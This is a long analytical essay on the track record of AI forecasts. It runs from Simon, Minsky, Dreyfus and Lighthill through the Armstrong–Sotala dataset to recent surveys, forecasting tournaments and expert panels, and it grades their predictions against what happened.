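The chess prediction took almost 40 years to come true instead of ten. A few months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Sullivan (1997) noted in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* that the match was not for an official world title, although most people considered Kasparov the best player alive. Sullivan also chose the algebra proof as the closest match for the theorem prediction, but pointed out that the program had not discovered the theorem, because a mathematician had posed the problem in the 1930s.

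Nobody can score the music prediction without knowing which critics count. In the same speech, Simon reported that a competent judge already found one computer's compositions "aesthetically interesting", so a lenient grader could have marked the prediction correct when Simon made it.

Simon's most quoted prediction is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts to their original sources, dates it to 1960, so its deadline was 1980. Writers often date it to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book. Muehlhauser adds that Simon expected people to keep many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and so may not have been predicting machines as intelligent as people.

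This defence is only partly convincing. Simon was applying comparative advantage, the economic principle that people can keep the jobs where machines' lead over them is smallest, even if machines are better at everything. His list of surviving jobs therefore softens his forecast about employment but not his claim about what machines would be able to do, and that claim was wrong.

The mathematician I. J. Good was more careful than Simon, since he usually gave a range or a probability. In 1959 he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, so it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, before 2000. By 1970 he expected it around 1994, give or take ten years. His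 central estimate was then about 15 years later than it had been in 1959, although he may not have meant exactly the same machine each time.

Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth organisers, wrote in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his lifetime. He was 33 and lived until 2016. In 1967 he wrote more confidently that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". A generation is usually 25 or 30 years, so this forecast failed in the 1990s.

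The most extreme prediction of the period may be a misquotation. In November 1970, Life magazine quoted Minsky as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bertram Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with the journalist, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. The journalist also misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot he was writing about, and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

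Minsky said much later that he had agreed with McCarthy's remark that an intelligent system would take between four and 400 years to build. Muehlhauser could not find either man saying anything like this before 1977, so Minsky's recollection is weak evidence of what they believed in 1970. The Life quotation is too unreliable to count for or against Minsky, but his 1967 prediction was wrong regardless.

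### Why the optimism seemed reasonable

The early programs did things that most people find hard. Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a famous treatise on the foundations of mathematics. Arthur Samuel's program played decent checkers, and an improved version beat a former Connecticut champion. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), even the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the field's best-known critic, called the first work on games very impressive.

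Simon mentioned several more programs in his speech, which Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints at length. One learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, and another designed small electric motors from customers' specifications. He warned that examples were "still very few", but said he based his predictions on them and on the speed of research.

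Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014) that the Dartmouth forecast would have seemed the most reliable one available at the time. The forecasters included Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, who designed one of IBM's first mass-produced computers. They had spent their careers reducing complicated problems to simple models and solving them. Computers were already doing calculations that had required highly skilled people, so it was natural to assume that they would soon do things any child can, such as understand a sentence.

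Many early researchers also believed that a program would need the core of human intelligence to play great chess. As late as 1976, Good wrote that a program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace of" an ultraintelligent machine, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's article *When Will AI Be Created?* Deep Blue was later stronger than almost every grandmaster, but it could only play chess.

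Even in 1955, researchers had reasons to doubt that machines would think soon. Philosophers had long pointed out how complicated the mind is, and computers had very little capacity. Rochester's IBM 701 had about nine kilobytes of memory. Anyone who expected such a machine to think was assuming that thinking requires only a small fraction of what the brain does. The Dartmouth organisers acknowledged that their computers might be too small and slow, but decided that the major obstacle was a lack of good programs. In 1961 Minsky doubted that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, but he still thought it possible. A Samsung phone from 2015 is about 2.9 million times as fast as a 704.

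### The first-step fallacy

A 1982 Fortune article that Muehlhauser quotes blamed many of AI's disappointments on the "first-step fallacy". People commit it when they see a simple program work and conclude that more work of the same kind will produce a machine with practical intelligence. Sometimes they are right, but researchers usually solve the easiest problems first, so their early speed is a poor guide to how long the rest will take.

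Suppose a project consists of ten problems. The first eight take a month each, and the last two take twenty years each. After eight months the researchers have solved 80% of the problems, and someone who extends the trend will expect them to finish in two more months, when they actually need another forty years.

Machine translation followed roughly this course. Researchers had a working mechanical dictionary by 1954, and many thought a full translation system was close. Dreyfus quotes Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a researcher in the field, as explaining that his colleagues had quickly solved many problems, but "just the simplest ones". American government agencies spent about $16 million on the problem over ten years. In 1966 an official committee found that no machine had translated general scientific text and none was likely to soon. The government cancelled the funding.

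Chess was harder than checkers because a program had many more possible lines of play to consider. A chess player typically has about 30 legal moves, so examining every possibility for four turns, two by each player, means considering 30⁴, or 810,000, lines of play. For six turns the number is 729 million. Each further turn multiplies the work by 30, so even a computer a million times faster can look only about four turns further ahead. A program that played legal but bad chess in 1957 was therefore much further from the world championship than it looked, although later programmers found ways to skip most of the useless lines.

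In 1960, Herbert Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems about numbers in three years, but in 1963 they were not. Gelernter had built a program that successfully proved theorems in school geometry, and he was forecasting only three years ahead, so neither ignorance of the field nor a long horizon can explain his error.

### Moravec's paradox

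The founders also misjudged which tasks would be hardest. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that abstract reasoning needs very little computation, while seeing and moving need an enormous amount. People tend to assume the opposite because they see without effort but have to concentrate to do algebra. Moravec attributed the paradox to evolution, which had hundreds of millions of years to refine sight and movement but very little time to refine abstract reasoning.

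Good used almost the same argument in 1962. He pointed out that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, and that only the last million were in human form. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, and that going from there to a baby and then to Isaac Newton would be mostly a matter of money. He was right that the lizard was the hard part, but he badly underestimated its difficulty when he guessed that all this would happen by 1978.

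Others also understood part of the problem. Simon's list of jobs that people would keep included work in "relatively rough" physical surroundings. At a panel discussion in 1961, Shannon said that pattern recognition, judgement and insight were unusually difficult for computers, and that they might require a different type of machine altogether. So some people did know that perception and language would be hard, although few seem to have realised how hard.

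Moravec's paradox explains the early failures better than it predicts the order of later successes. Neural networks became good at recognising objects in photographs in the 2010s, years before AI proved a major theorem. The paradox might have led a forecaster to expect the reverse. The informal version of the paradox, that everything easy for people is hard for computers and vice versa, is too simple.

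Experts can misjudge difficulty even within their own subject. According to a story MIRI repeats, the mathematician David Hilbert told an audience in the early 1920s that probably all of them would live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and some would see a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He expected none of them to see a proof that a certain number involving the square root of two is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Mathematicians found that proof within a few years, but they didn't prove Fermat's Last Theorem until the mid-1990s, when the Riemann hypothesis was still open.

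### Were the sceptics better forecasters?

Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for RAND, although he had no background in computing. He saw the same pattern of dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulties in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He found that Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves in 1960. He also found that no program could yet play even amateur chess, two years before one was predicted to become world champion.

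Dreyfus thought the difficulties had a common cause. People can be vaguely aware of a whole situation without examining each part, separate the essential from the incidental, and use context to cope with ambiguity. He argued that programs of the time could do none of these things and that faster searching would not help.

Muehlhauser expected the report to be unimpressive but judged it largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons". Armstrong and colleagues judged it similarly, and added that AI researchers in 1965 had little reason to trust an outsider who had no relevant expertise and made fun of them.

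But Dreyfus was wrong about what digital computers would never do. He wrote that significant progress on the harder kinds of thinking would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the human brain was the only existing model. Digital computers now play chess better than any person and translate ordinary text well. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, reviewed the four areas where Dreyfus saw stagnation and concluded that neural networks by then outperformed people in all of them except problem solving.

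Dreyfus's defenders can reply that he often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a computer running the hand-written rules and searches of the 1960s. On that reading he was right about translation and pattern recognition, because the neural networks that later succeeded at them learn from examples instead. Chess still counts against him. A program beat Dreyfus himself in 1967, and Deep Blue, a much stronger program, later won mainly by searching an enormous number of moves, the method he thought would fail.

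The AI researcher Seymour Papert had identified the weak point in Dreyfus's argument, which was that it left no room for algorithms no one had yet thought of. In his reply, reproduced in Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, he accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that none could.

Dreyfus also gave no dates or probabilities, so it is hard to compare his accuracy with the optimists'. For the first thirty years, "a computer won't become chess champion" was the better forecast, but anyone who still believed it in the 1990s would have been wrong.

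By then chess programmers had gone from expecting success far too early to mostly expecting it too late. When the chess writer David Levy asked 43 participants at the 1989 computer championship when a program would beat the human champion, one chose the correct year, 1997. Thirteen chose earlier years, 28 chose later ones and one answered "never". MIRI notes that computer chess had been improving steadily for two decades, and that forecasters who extended the trend came very close to the right year.

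The other famous sceptic of the period was James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician whom Britain's Science Research Council asked to review the field. He spent two months on the *Lighthill Report* (1973), and McCarthy remarked in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the subject. Lighthill saw respectable progress in practical automation and in computer models of the brain. He thought the work connecting the two, mainly building general-purpose robots, had achieved much less, and he called progress in speech recognition and translation very disappointing.

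Lighthill was mostly judging past work, but his pessimism was a good guide to the next decade. This was partly because his report contributed to a loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost ten years. The report had much less influence in the United States, but one historian of AI found that even there, the intelligent machine seemed no closer at the end of the 1970s than it had ten years earlier.

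He did worse over a longer period. He doubted that brain modelling and automation had enough in common to form a single field. Neural networks began as simplified models of nerve cells, so they belonged to brain research in his scheme, but engineers now use them for speech recognition and translation, which he classed as automation.

### What other researchers expected

Simon and Minsky were not typical. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications did not mention how soon machines would match people, and researchers who thought it would take a long time had less reason to write about it. Shannon, who had helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, wrote in 1963 that machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future". He did not expect spectacular results from neural networks in the next decade or two.

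At the 1961 panel discussion, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, that he was underestimating computers. When Minsky offered to bet that a computer would eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked, "Will I live so long?" and said he was not at all converted.

Muehlhauser guesses that if he had studied the field in the 1960s for more than 40 hours, he would probably have agreed with Shannon and Pierce, but that if he had spent fewer than 15, the optimists might well have convinced him. He admits he can't be sure, because he read the old arguments already knowing how things turned out.

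The earliest known survey of AI researchers dates from 1972. Donald Michie, who worked on AI in Edinburgh, reported how long 67 British and American computer scientists in or close to the field thought it would take to build computers with "intelligence at adult human level".

| Answer in 1972 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

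These answers do not fit the view that most people in the field expected success within a few years. MIRI thinks the respondents did pretty well, because the most common answer was "more than 50 years" and no such machine existed by 2022. That is generous, because most respondents wrongly expected one by then, and those who were right gave no upper limit on how long it would take.

By the time of Michie's 1972 survey, many researchers had already seen their early methods fail on larger problems. His respondents may therefore have been more cautious than they would have been in 1960, when nobody seems to have surveyed them.

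After about 1973, few experts publicly predicted human-level AI. AI boomed again in the 1980s, but Muehlhauser thinks investors and researchers were mostly excited about expert systems, programs that applied human specialists' rules to narrow jobs such as configuring computer orders. In 1984, senior researchers were already warning one another that expectations were too high and that an "AI winter" might follow.

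### Ninety-five dated predictions

A few famous quotations cannot show how accurate AI forecasters were in general. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers had found by searching the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If a forecaster gave a year with a 50% probability, he used that year. For a range, he used the midpoint, and if someone had collected several experts' opinions, he used the median expert's prediction. When a prediction was about a somewhat weaker or stronger machine, he did not adjust the date.

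These rules made the predictions comparable but discarded what the forecasters had said about their uncertainty. In 1977, for example, McCarthy said that AI would take "five to 500 years", which the midpoint rule would turn into a prediction for 2229. Armstrong also had to guess how to read some wording. He could date a prediction of "within forty years" to 20 years ahead, the midpoint of the range, or to 40 years ahead, the end of it.

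Even allowing for this, gaps of fifty years between the forecasters' dates were common. Excluding seven dates later than 2100, the predictions had a standard deviation of 26 years. Most of them must therefore be wrong by decades, whenever AI arrives. However, AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) points out that the combined distribution of forecasts can be fairly informative even when individual forecasts are badly wrong.

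Armstrong and Sotala had a theoretical reason to expect predictions about AI to be poor. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they do the same kind of task repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Someone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive does it once and may wait decades to learn whether they were right.

They also tested the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, more than in any other period of equal length. One cynical explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make a researcher's work sound important, but far enough away that the researcher will retire before anyone can prove the prediction wrong.

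A forecaster can keep saying "twenty years" without being cynical or irrational. Suppose AI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year. The chance that it doesn't arrive within twenty years is 0.966²⁰, or about 50%, so the median arrival date is twenty years away, and it will still be twenty years away after a year without AI. But a forecaster who is unsure of the yearly chance should lower their estimate of it a little each year AI doesn't arrive, so their forecast should slowly grow longer than twenty years unless other evidence offsets this.

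The cluster may also depend on whose predictions were easy to find. Muehlhauser classified 65 individual forecasts from the collection and found that 46 came from three groups: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from futurists who mostly knew one another in the 1990s, and 23 from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Forecasts from people who influence one another are not independent evidence. AI Impacts considers the evidence for a cluster weak and sees little reason to attribute it to bias.

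Armstrong and Sotala found it more worrying that 15 predictions that had already failed had placed AI about as many years ahead as the rest did. But only predictions with dates before 2012 could have failed by then, so the failures were bound to include few long-range predictions. A 1970 prediction that AI would arrive in 2050, for example, could not be among them. The similarity is therefore poor evidence that later forecasters were repeating the old mistakes.

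### The mislabelled column

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everybody else's, which suggested that AI researchers knew nothing useful about when AI would arrive. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this conclusion came from a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

Their published data did not record who was an expert. One column recorded how each forecaster chose a date, and it listed "expert authority" 62 times, which was also the number of experts in the paper. The label apparently meant that the prediction relied on an expert's unexplained judgement. A journalist who repeated researchers' opinions could therefore have counted as an expert, while an AI researcher who gave reasons for a date would not have. Five people, including Good, Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both the expert and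 non-expert groups.

Armstrong then compared the forecasters by occupation, using an edited version of the data.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These groups do differ, though Armstrong warned that the data were extremely sparse. AGI researchers were about as optimistic as futurists and much more optimistic than other AI researchers. They may have known something their colleagues did not, or they may have chosen to work on AGI because they already thought it was close. AI Impacts guesses that such selection makes a group's median predicted date about two decades earlier. Correcting the mistake therefore removed the evidence that experts know no more than other people, but did not show that they know more.

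The mistake does not affect the count of 34 predictions between 16 and 25 years ahead, because it includes everybody. Every group except "everyone else" still preferred dates 10 to 25 years away.

Nobody could check most of these forecasters' main predictions, because human-level AI had not arrived. Armstrong and colleagues instead tested the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They split the predictions into 172 statements and gave these in random order to nine volunteers, who could count a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers rated 42% of the statements true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest.

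Armstrong and colleagues considered 42% impressive because many of the statements were quite specific, but they had no baseline for comparison. Kurzweil scored himself far higher, at 102 out of 108. They advised trusting his method of extending trends in computing more than his judgement of his own record.

### Do people predict AI just before they die?

Some critics suspect that AI forecasters predict dates within their own lifetimes so that they can expect to see the result. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired magazine, named this idea the Maes–Garreau law after Pattie Maes, a computer scientist, and Joel Garreau, a writer. Maes had collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers. She reportedly found that the dates matched the years the forecasters would turn seventy. Nobody can check this because, according to Kelly, she did not keep the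 data.

If forecasters tended to predict that human-level AI would arrive near the end of their own lives, as the Maes-Garreau law claims, younger forecasters would expect a longer wait. Someone aged 30 who hopes to live to 80 would predict AI in about 50 years, and someone aged 60 in about 20. Age and predicted waiting time would have a strong negative correlation. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017, which is practically zero.

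Armstrong and Sotala tested the idea differently, by estimating when 55 of the forecasters would die. Only 12 had predicted that AI would arrive within five years of their estimated death, before or after. Both tests use versions of the same collection, so they are not independent. Still, the best available evidence is against the law, at least for human-level AI.

It might still hold for mind copying, because someone who fears death has an obvious reason to hope for that technology. A machine that can do human work would not necessarily keep anyone alive.

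## How have forecasts of AI made since 2016 turned out?

Forecasters of AI have kept much better records since 2016 than the founders of the field did. Organisers have put the same questions to large groups year after year, asked for probabilities, and decided in advance how to check the answers. Most of the forecasts that have come due looked only one to four years ahead, too short to count as long-range, but they do show whether people who followed AI understood how fast it was moving. They mostly underestimated its pace, but several famous predictions about jobs and cars expected change much too soon.

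### Four surveys of AI researchers

The research project AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when machines will be able to do the same for every occupation. The table gives the years by which the combined answers implied a 50% chance of each.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
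|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | Late 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The fourth survey, from December 2024, had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their view as "sooner than we thought".

Between 2016 and 2022, AI systems learned to write fluent text and predict the shapes of proteins, but the date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved by only one year. Over the next year, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, that date moved 13 years closer. People should revise their forecasts after a surprise, but this revision is hard to reconcile with the same researchers' answers about particular tasks. Grace and colleagues compared 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys. On average, the expected dates moved only one year earlier, and for 11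 tasks they moved later. Respondents may have changed their minds about tasks that were not on the list, or they may have answered the question about every task from an overall impression of the field.

In 2016, researchers expected AI to write a high-school history essay worthy of a high grade in about 2026, but chatbots could do it by 2023. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker in about 2022, but no robot could do it by then.

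### Two dates that cannot both be right

We can already tell that some of the survey's answers are badly wrong. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, yet in 2023 the forecast date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, 69 years later. If the two milestones are really one event, at least one of the forecasts must be off by more than 34 years, whenever that event happens.

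Different people answered the two questions, 1,714 the first and 774 the second, so no one necessarily contradicted himself. But random groups that large should hold nearly the same opinions on average. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022, so it is not due to chance.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes it. The order of the questions may be responsible. Before estimating when every occupation would be automated, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought machines would take over last. Someone who has just thought about a job that is very hard to automate may give a later date.

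The format of a question also affects the forecast. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the year by which an event would have a 50% chance of happening, and asked the other half how likely it was to happen within given numbers of years. For machines doing every task, respondents' answers put the 50% point 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. This difference is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The shift was still real, because even 34 years is shorter than the 37 years in 2022's combined answer.

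*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers. Adamczewski merged the questions about tasks and occupations and took the median respondent at each date, which gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048. Many respondents were almost certain that machines could do every occupation by 2100 and many others were almost certain of the opposite, a disagreement that a single median year hides. Adamczewski also found that people had quoted the earlier date, for tasks, far more often than the later one, for occupations.

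His figure of 2073 reasonably summarizes what the respondents said, but merging two inconsistent answers does not make the result accurate. The inconsistency shows that the wording of a question can move researchers' dates by decades, though not which answer is wrong, so the exact year is a poor basis for planning.

### Steinhardt's contest

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, organised one of the first contests to test forecasts of AI progress properly. Forecasters competed for prizes by predicting the best scores that AI systems would have reached on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Benchmarks are standard tests for comparing AI systems. The forecasters gave a full probability distribution for each score.

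| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 57% | 68% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73% | 75% |
| Classifying images that someone has altered to fool the system | 70% | 67% |

The best system had scored about 7% on MATH when the contest began. The forecasters expected a score of about 52% in 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly optimistic. A Google model came close to that score three years early. But the forecasters were nearly right about videos and slightly too optimistic about altered images, so they had underestimated language models in particular rather than AI in general.

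Before the 2023 results came out, Steinhardt collected new forecasts from several groups that knew about this miss. He and the users of the forecasting site Metaculus were well calibrated on MATH and MMLU. The AI experts he had hired gave similar medians but were too confident. Superforecasters predicted slightly too little progress, and forecasters without special credentials predicted far too little on MMLU. Two benchmarks are a tiny sample, but some people had learned from the first miss.

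### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In a much larger exercise, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 superforecasters and specialists between June and October 2022 to answer questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Its report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, scores the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

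The participants were most surprised by AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

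The climate questions suggest that superforecasters don't simply expect all technologies to move slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and specialists' was 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Superforecasters forecast a 2024 cost of $4.50 a kilogram and specialists $3.50, but it was $7.50.

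Over all the resolved questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple baselines, "no change" and "the trend continues". These baselines did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. On the AI benchmarks, however, "no change" would have been a terrible forecast. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy considerably. There is weak evidence that this median beat "no change", but it did not beat "the trend continues".

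The institute had hoped that accuracy on short-range questions would show whose long-range forecasts to trust. It found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy up to 2025 and the risks they expected by 2100. People who thought AI might well cause a catastrophe this century were about as accurate as people who thought it very unlikely.

### An expert panel and one of its members

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 to regularly collect forecasts of AI progress from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Benjamin Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, joined the panel that August. Most of this table comes from the comparison of forecasts and results he published in October 2026.

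| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, 2026 | 14% (median expert), 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | About 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
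| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |

FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers. Todd expected AI to score 97% on it in 2030, and models nearly reached that score more than three years early. LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected a score of 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by the end of 2030, but models had passed that score five years earlier.

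The third row uses a measure from METR, a group that tests AI systems. METR rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. When the Forecasting Research Institute put this question to the panel on 20 April 2026, the longest tasks that AI could reliably complete took a skilled person about an hour and a half. On 8 May, before the survey had closed but probably after some panellists had answered, METR published a result for Anthropic's new Mythos model that overtook a forecast for the end of the year.

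Todd reports that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress more than AI experts did. Progress stayed within the ranges he gave in three of his own formal forecasts and was much faster than he predicted in the other two. Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and most of them are about mathematics, software and revenue, where AI has advanced especially quickly. Forecasts about household robots might have turned out to overestimate progress.

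Readers can also misunderstand a forecast before anyone scores it. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) and others reported that the average LEAP expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute had described the result that way itself, but it had asked the experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the "rapid" scenario was the closest match. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would give the same answer as someone who sees a 23% chance of unmistakably rapid progress. The blogger titotal pointed out the error, and the institute corrected its wording, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

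### The Millennium problems

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize problems. By 2025, mathematicians had solved only one, and several groups had forecast when AI would solve such a problem.

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | 50% chance by about 2050 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 survey | 50% chance by about 2054 |
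| LEAP experts | 20% chance by 2030 |
| Todd | 7% chance by December 2027 |
| Top forecasters, summer 2026 | 5% chance by the end of 2026 |

In September 2026, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. Todd notes that by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

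The researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to take about 29 years to be able to do the task, but AI solved it 21 months later, in September 2026. The task may already have been feasible in 2025 under the survey's definition, because Grace and colleagues called a task feasible once a leading laboratory could make AI do it within a year if it chose to.

A median date shows little about how much probability the researchers gave to an early solution. Someone whose median is 2054 could still have given 2026 a few per cent. The LEAP forecasts are more informative because they attach probabilities to nearer dates and use a less demanding criterion, which also counts AI that substantially helped to solve a problem. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the least optimistic quarter of LEAP experts gave this a 30% chance by 2040. The most optimistic quarter gave it 81%, so even they thought it might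 take fifteen years.

The 5% forecast reported in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) is the most surprising of the five. The best human forecasters, along with AI systems built for forecasting, made it only a few months before the Navier–Stokes solution. Things with a 5% chance do happen, and few people would have called 5% absurd at the time. But anyone who gave a 5% chance to one solution by the end of the year must have given a much lower chance to two.

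Todd attributes part of his error to thinking that, in mathematics, there might be a large gap between solving difficult problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new insights. Success on the first did carry over to the second this time, but his worry was sensible because the founders of AI had failed largely by assuming that early success on easy problems would carry over to hard ones.

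He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who saw the progress in mathematics coming. Schmidt made his prediction in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but so many prominent people make predictions about AI that one of them was likely to be right even if none of them had special skill.

### Radiologists, cars and Elon Musk

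Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Hospitals now use AI to help read scans, but many cannot find enough radiologists. Radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, discuss the results with other doctors and carry out procedures. In 2025 Hinton said that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Even so, a student who followed his advice would have avoided a profession that was short of people.

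Predictions about driverless cars failed in a similar way. In 2016, John Zimmer, the president of the taxi company Lyft, expected self-driving cars to provide most of its rides within five years, and private car ownership to all but end in major American cities by 2025. Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he expected a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. Driverless cars were possible, and Waymo began offering the public rides without a driver in Phoenix in 2020. But a car that handles 99% of situations still needs a driver for the rest, and engineers spent years working on those. Like the first researchers in machine translation, Zimmer and Musk had mistaken quick early progress for a sign that the work was nearly done.

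Musk has also kept moving his date for AI that outperforms people. In 2020, he expected AI to overtake humans by 2025. In 2024, he expected it to be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025, and in January 2026 he changed that to the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September 2026 and marked four as missed. Besides Hinton's and Musk's, the misses were Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The one hit was an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The website collects what it calls "the loudest public predictions", and moderate predictions rarely get that much attention, so one success out of five is a poor estimate of how often people in general are right about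 AI. Still, the hit was about a test and three of the four misses were about work, which may be significant.

Todd judges the heads of AI companies less harshly. In his comparison, they were only a little too optimistic. He suggests that anyone who expected something in six to 18 months when they promised it in six would have forecast well.

### A scenario that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the most detailed of the recent optimistic forecasts, though it presents the outcome as more alarming than welcome. It describes month by month how AI might take over AI research during 2027 and far surpass people soon afterwards.

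When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the 2025 predictions in their scenario, *AI 2027*, they calculated a pace of progress for each quantity. If the scenario has a score rising by a certain amount in 12 months and the rise actually takes 18, the pace is 12/18, or about 67%. Their headline figure of 65%, later 75%, depends on how they combine the predictions. Grouping them by category gave 58–66%, while counting each one separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They also judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule. Todd puts the pace at 70–90% and calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

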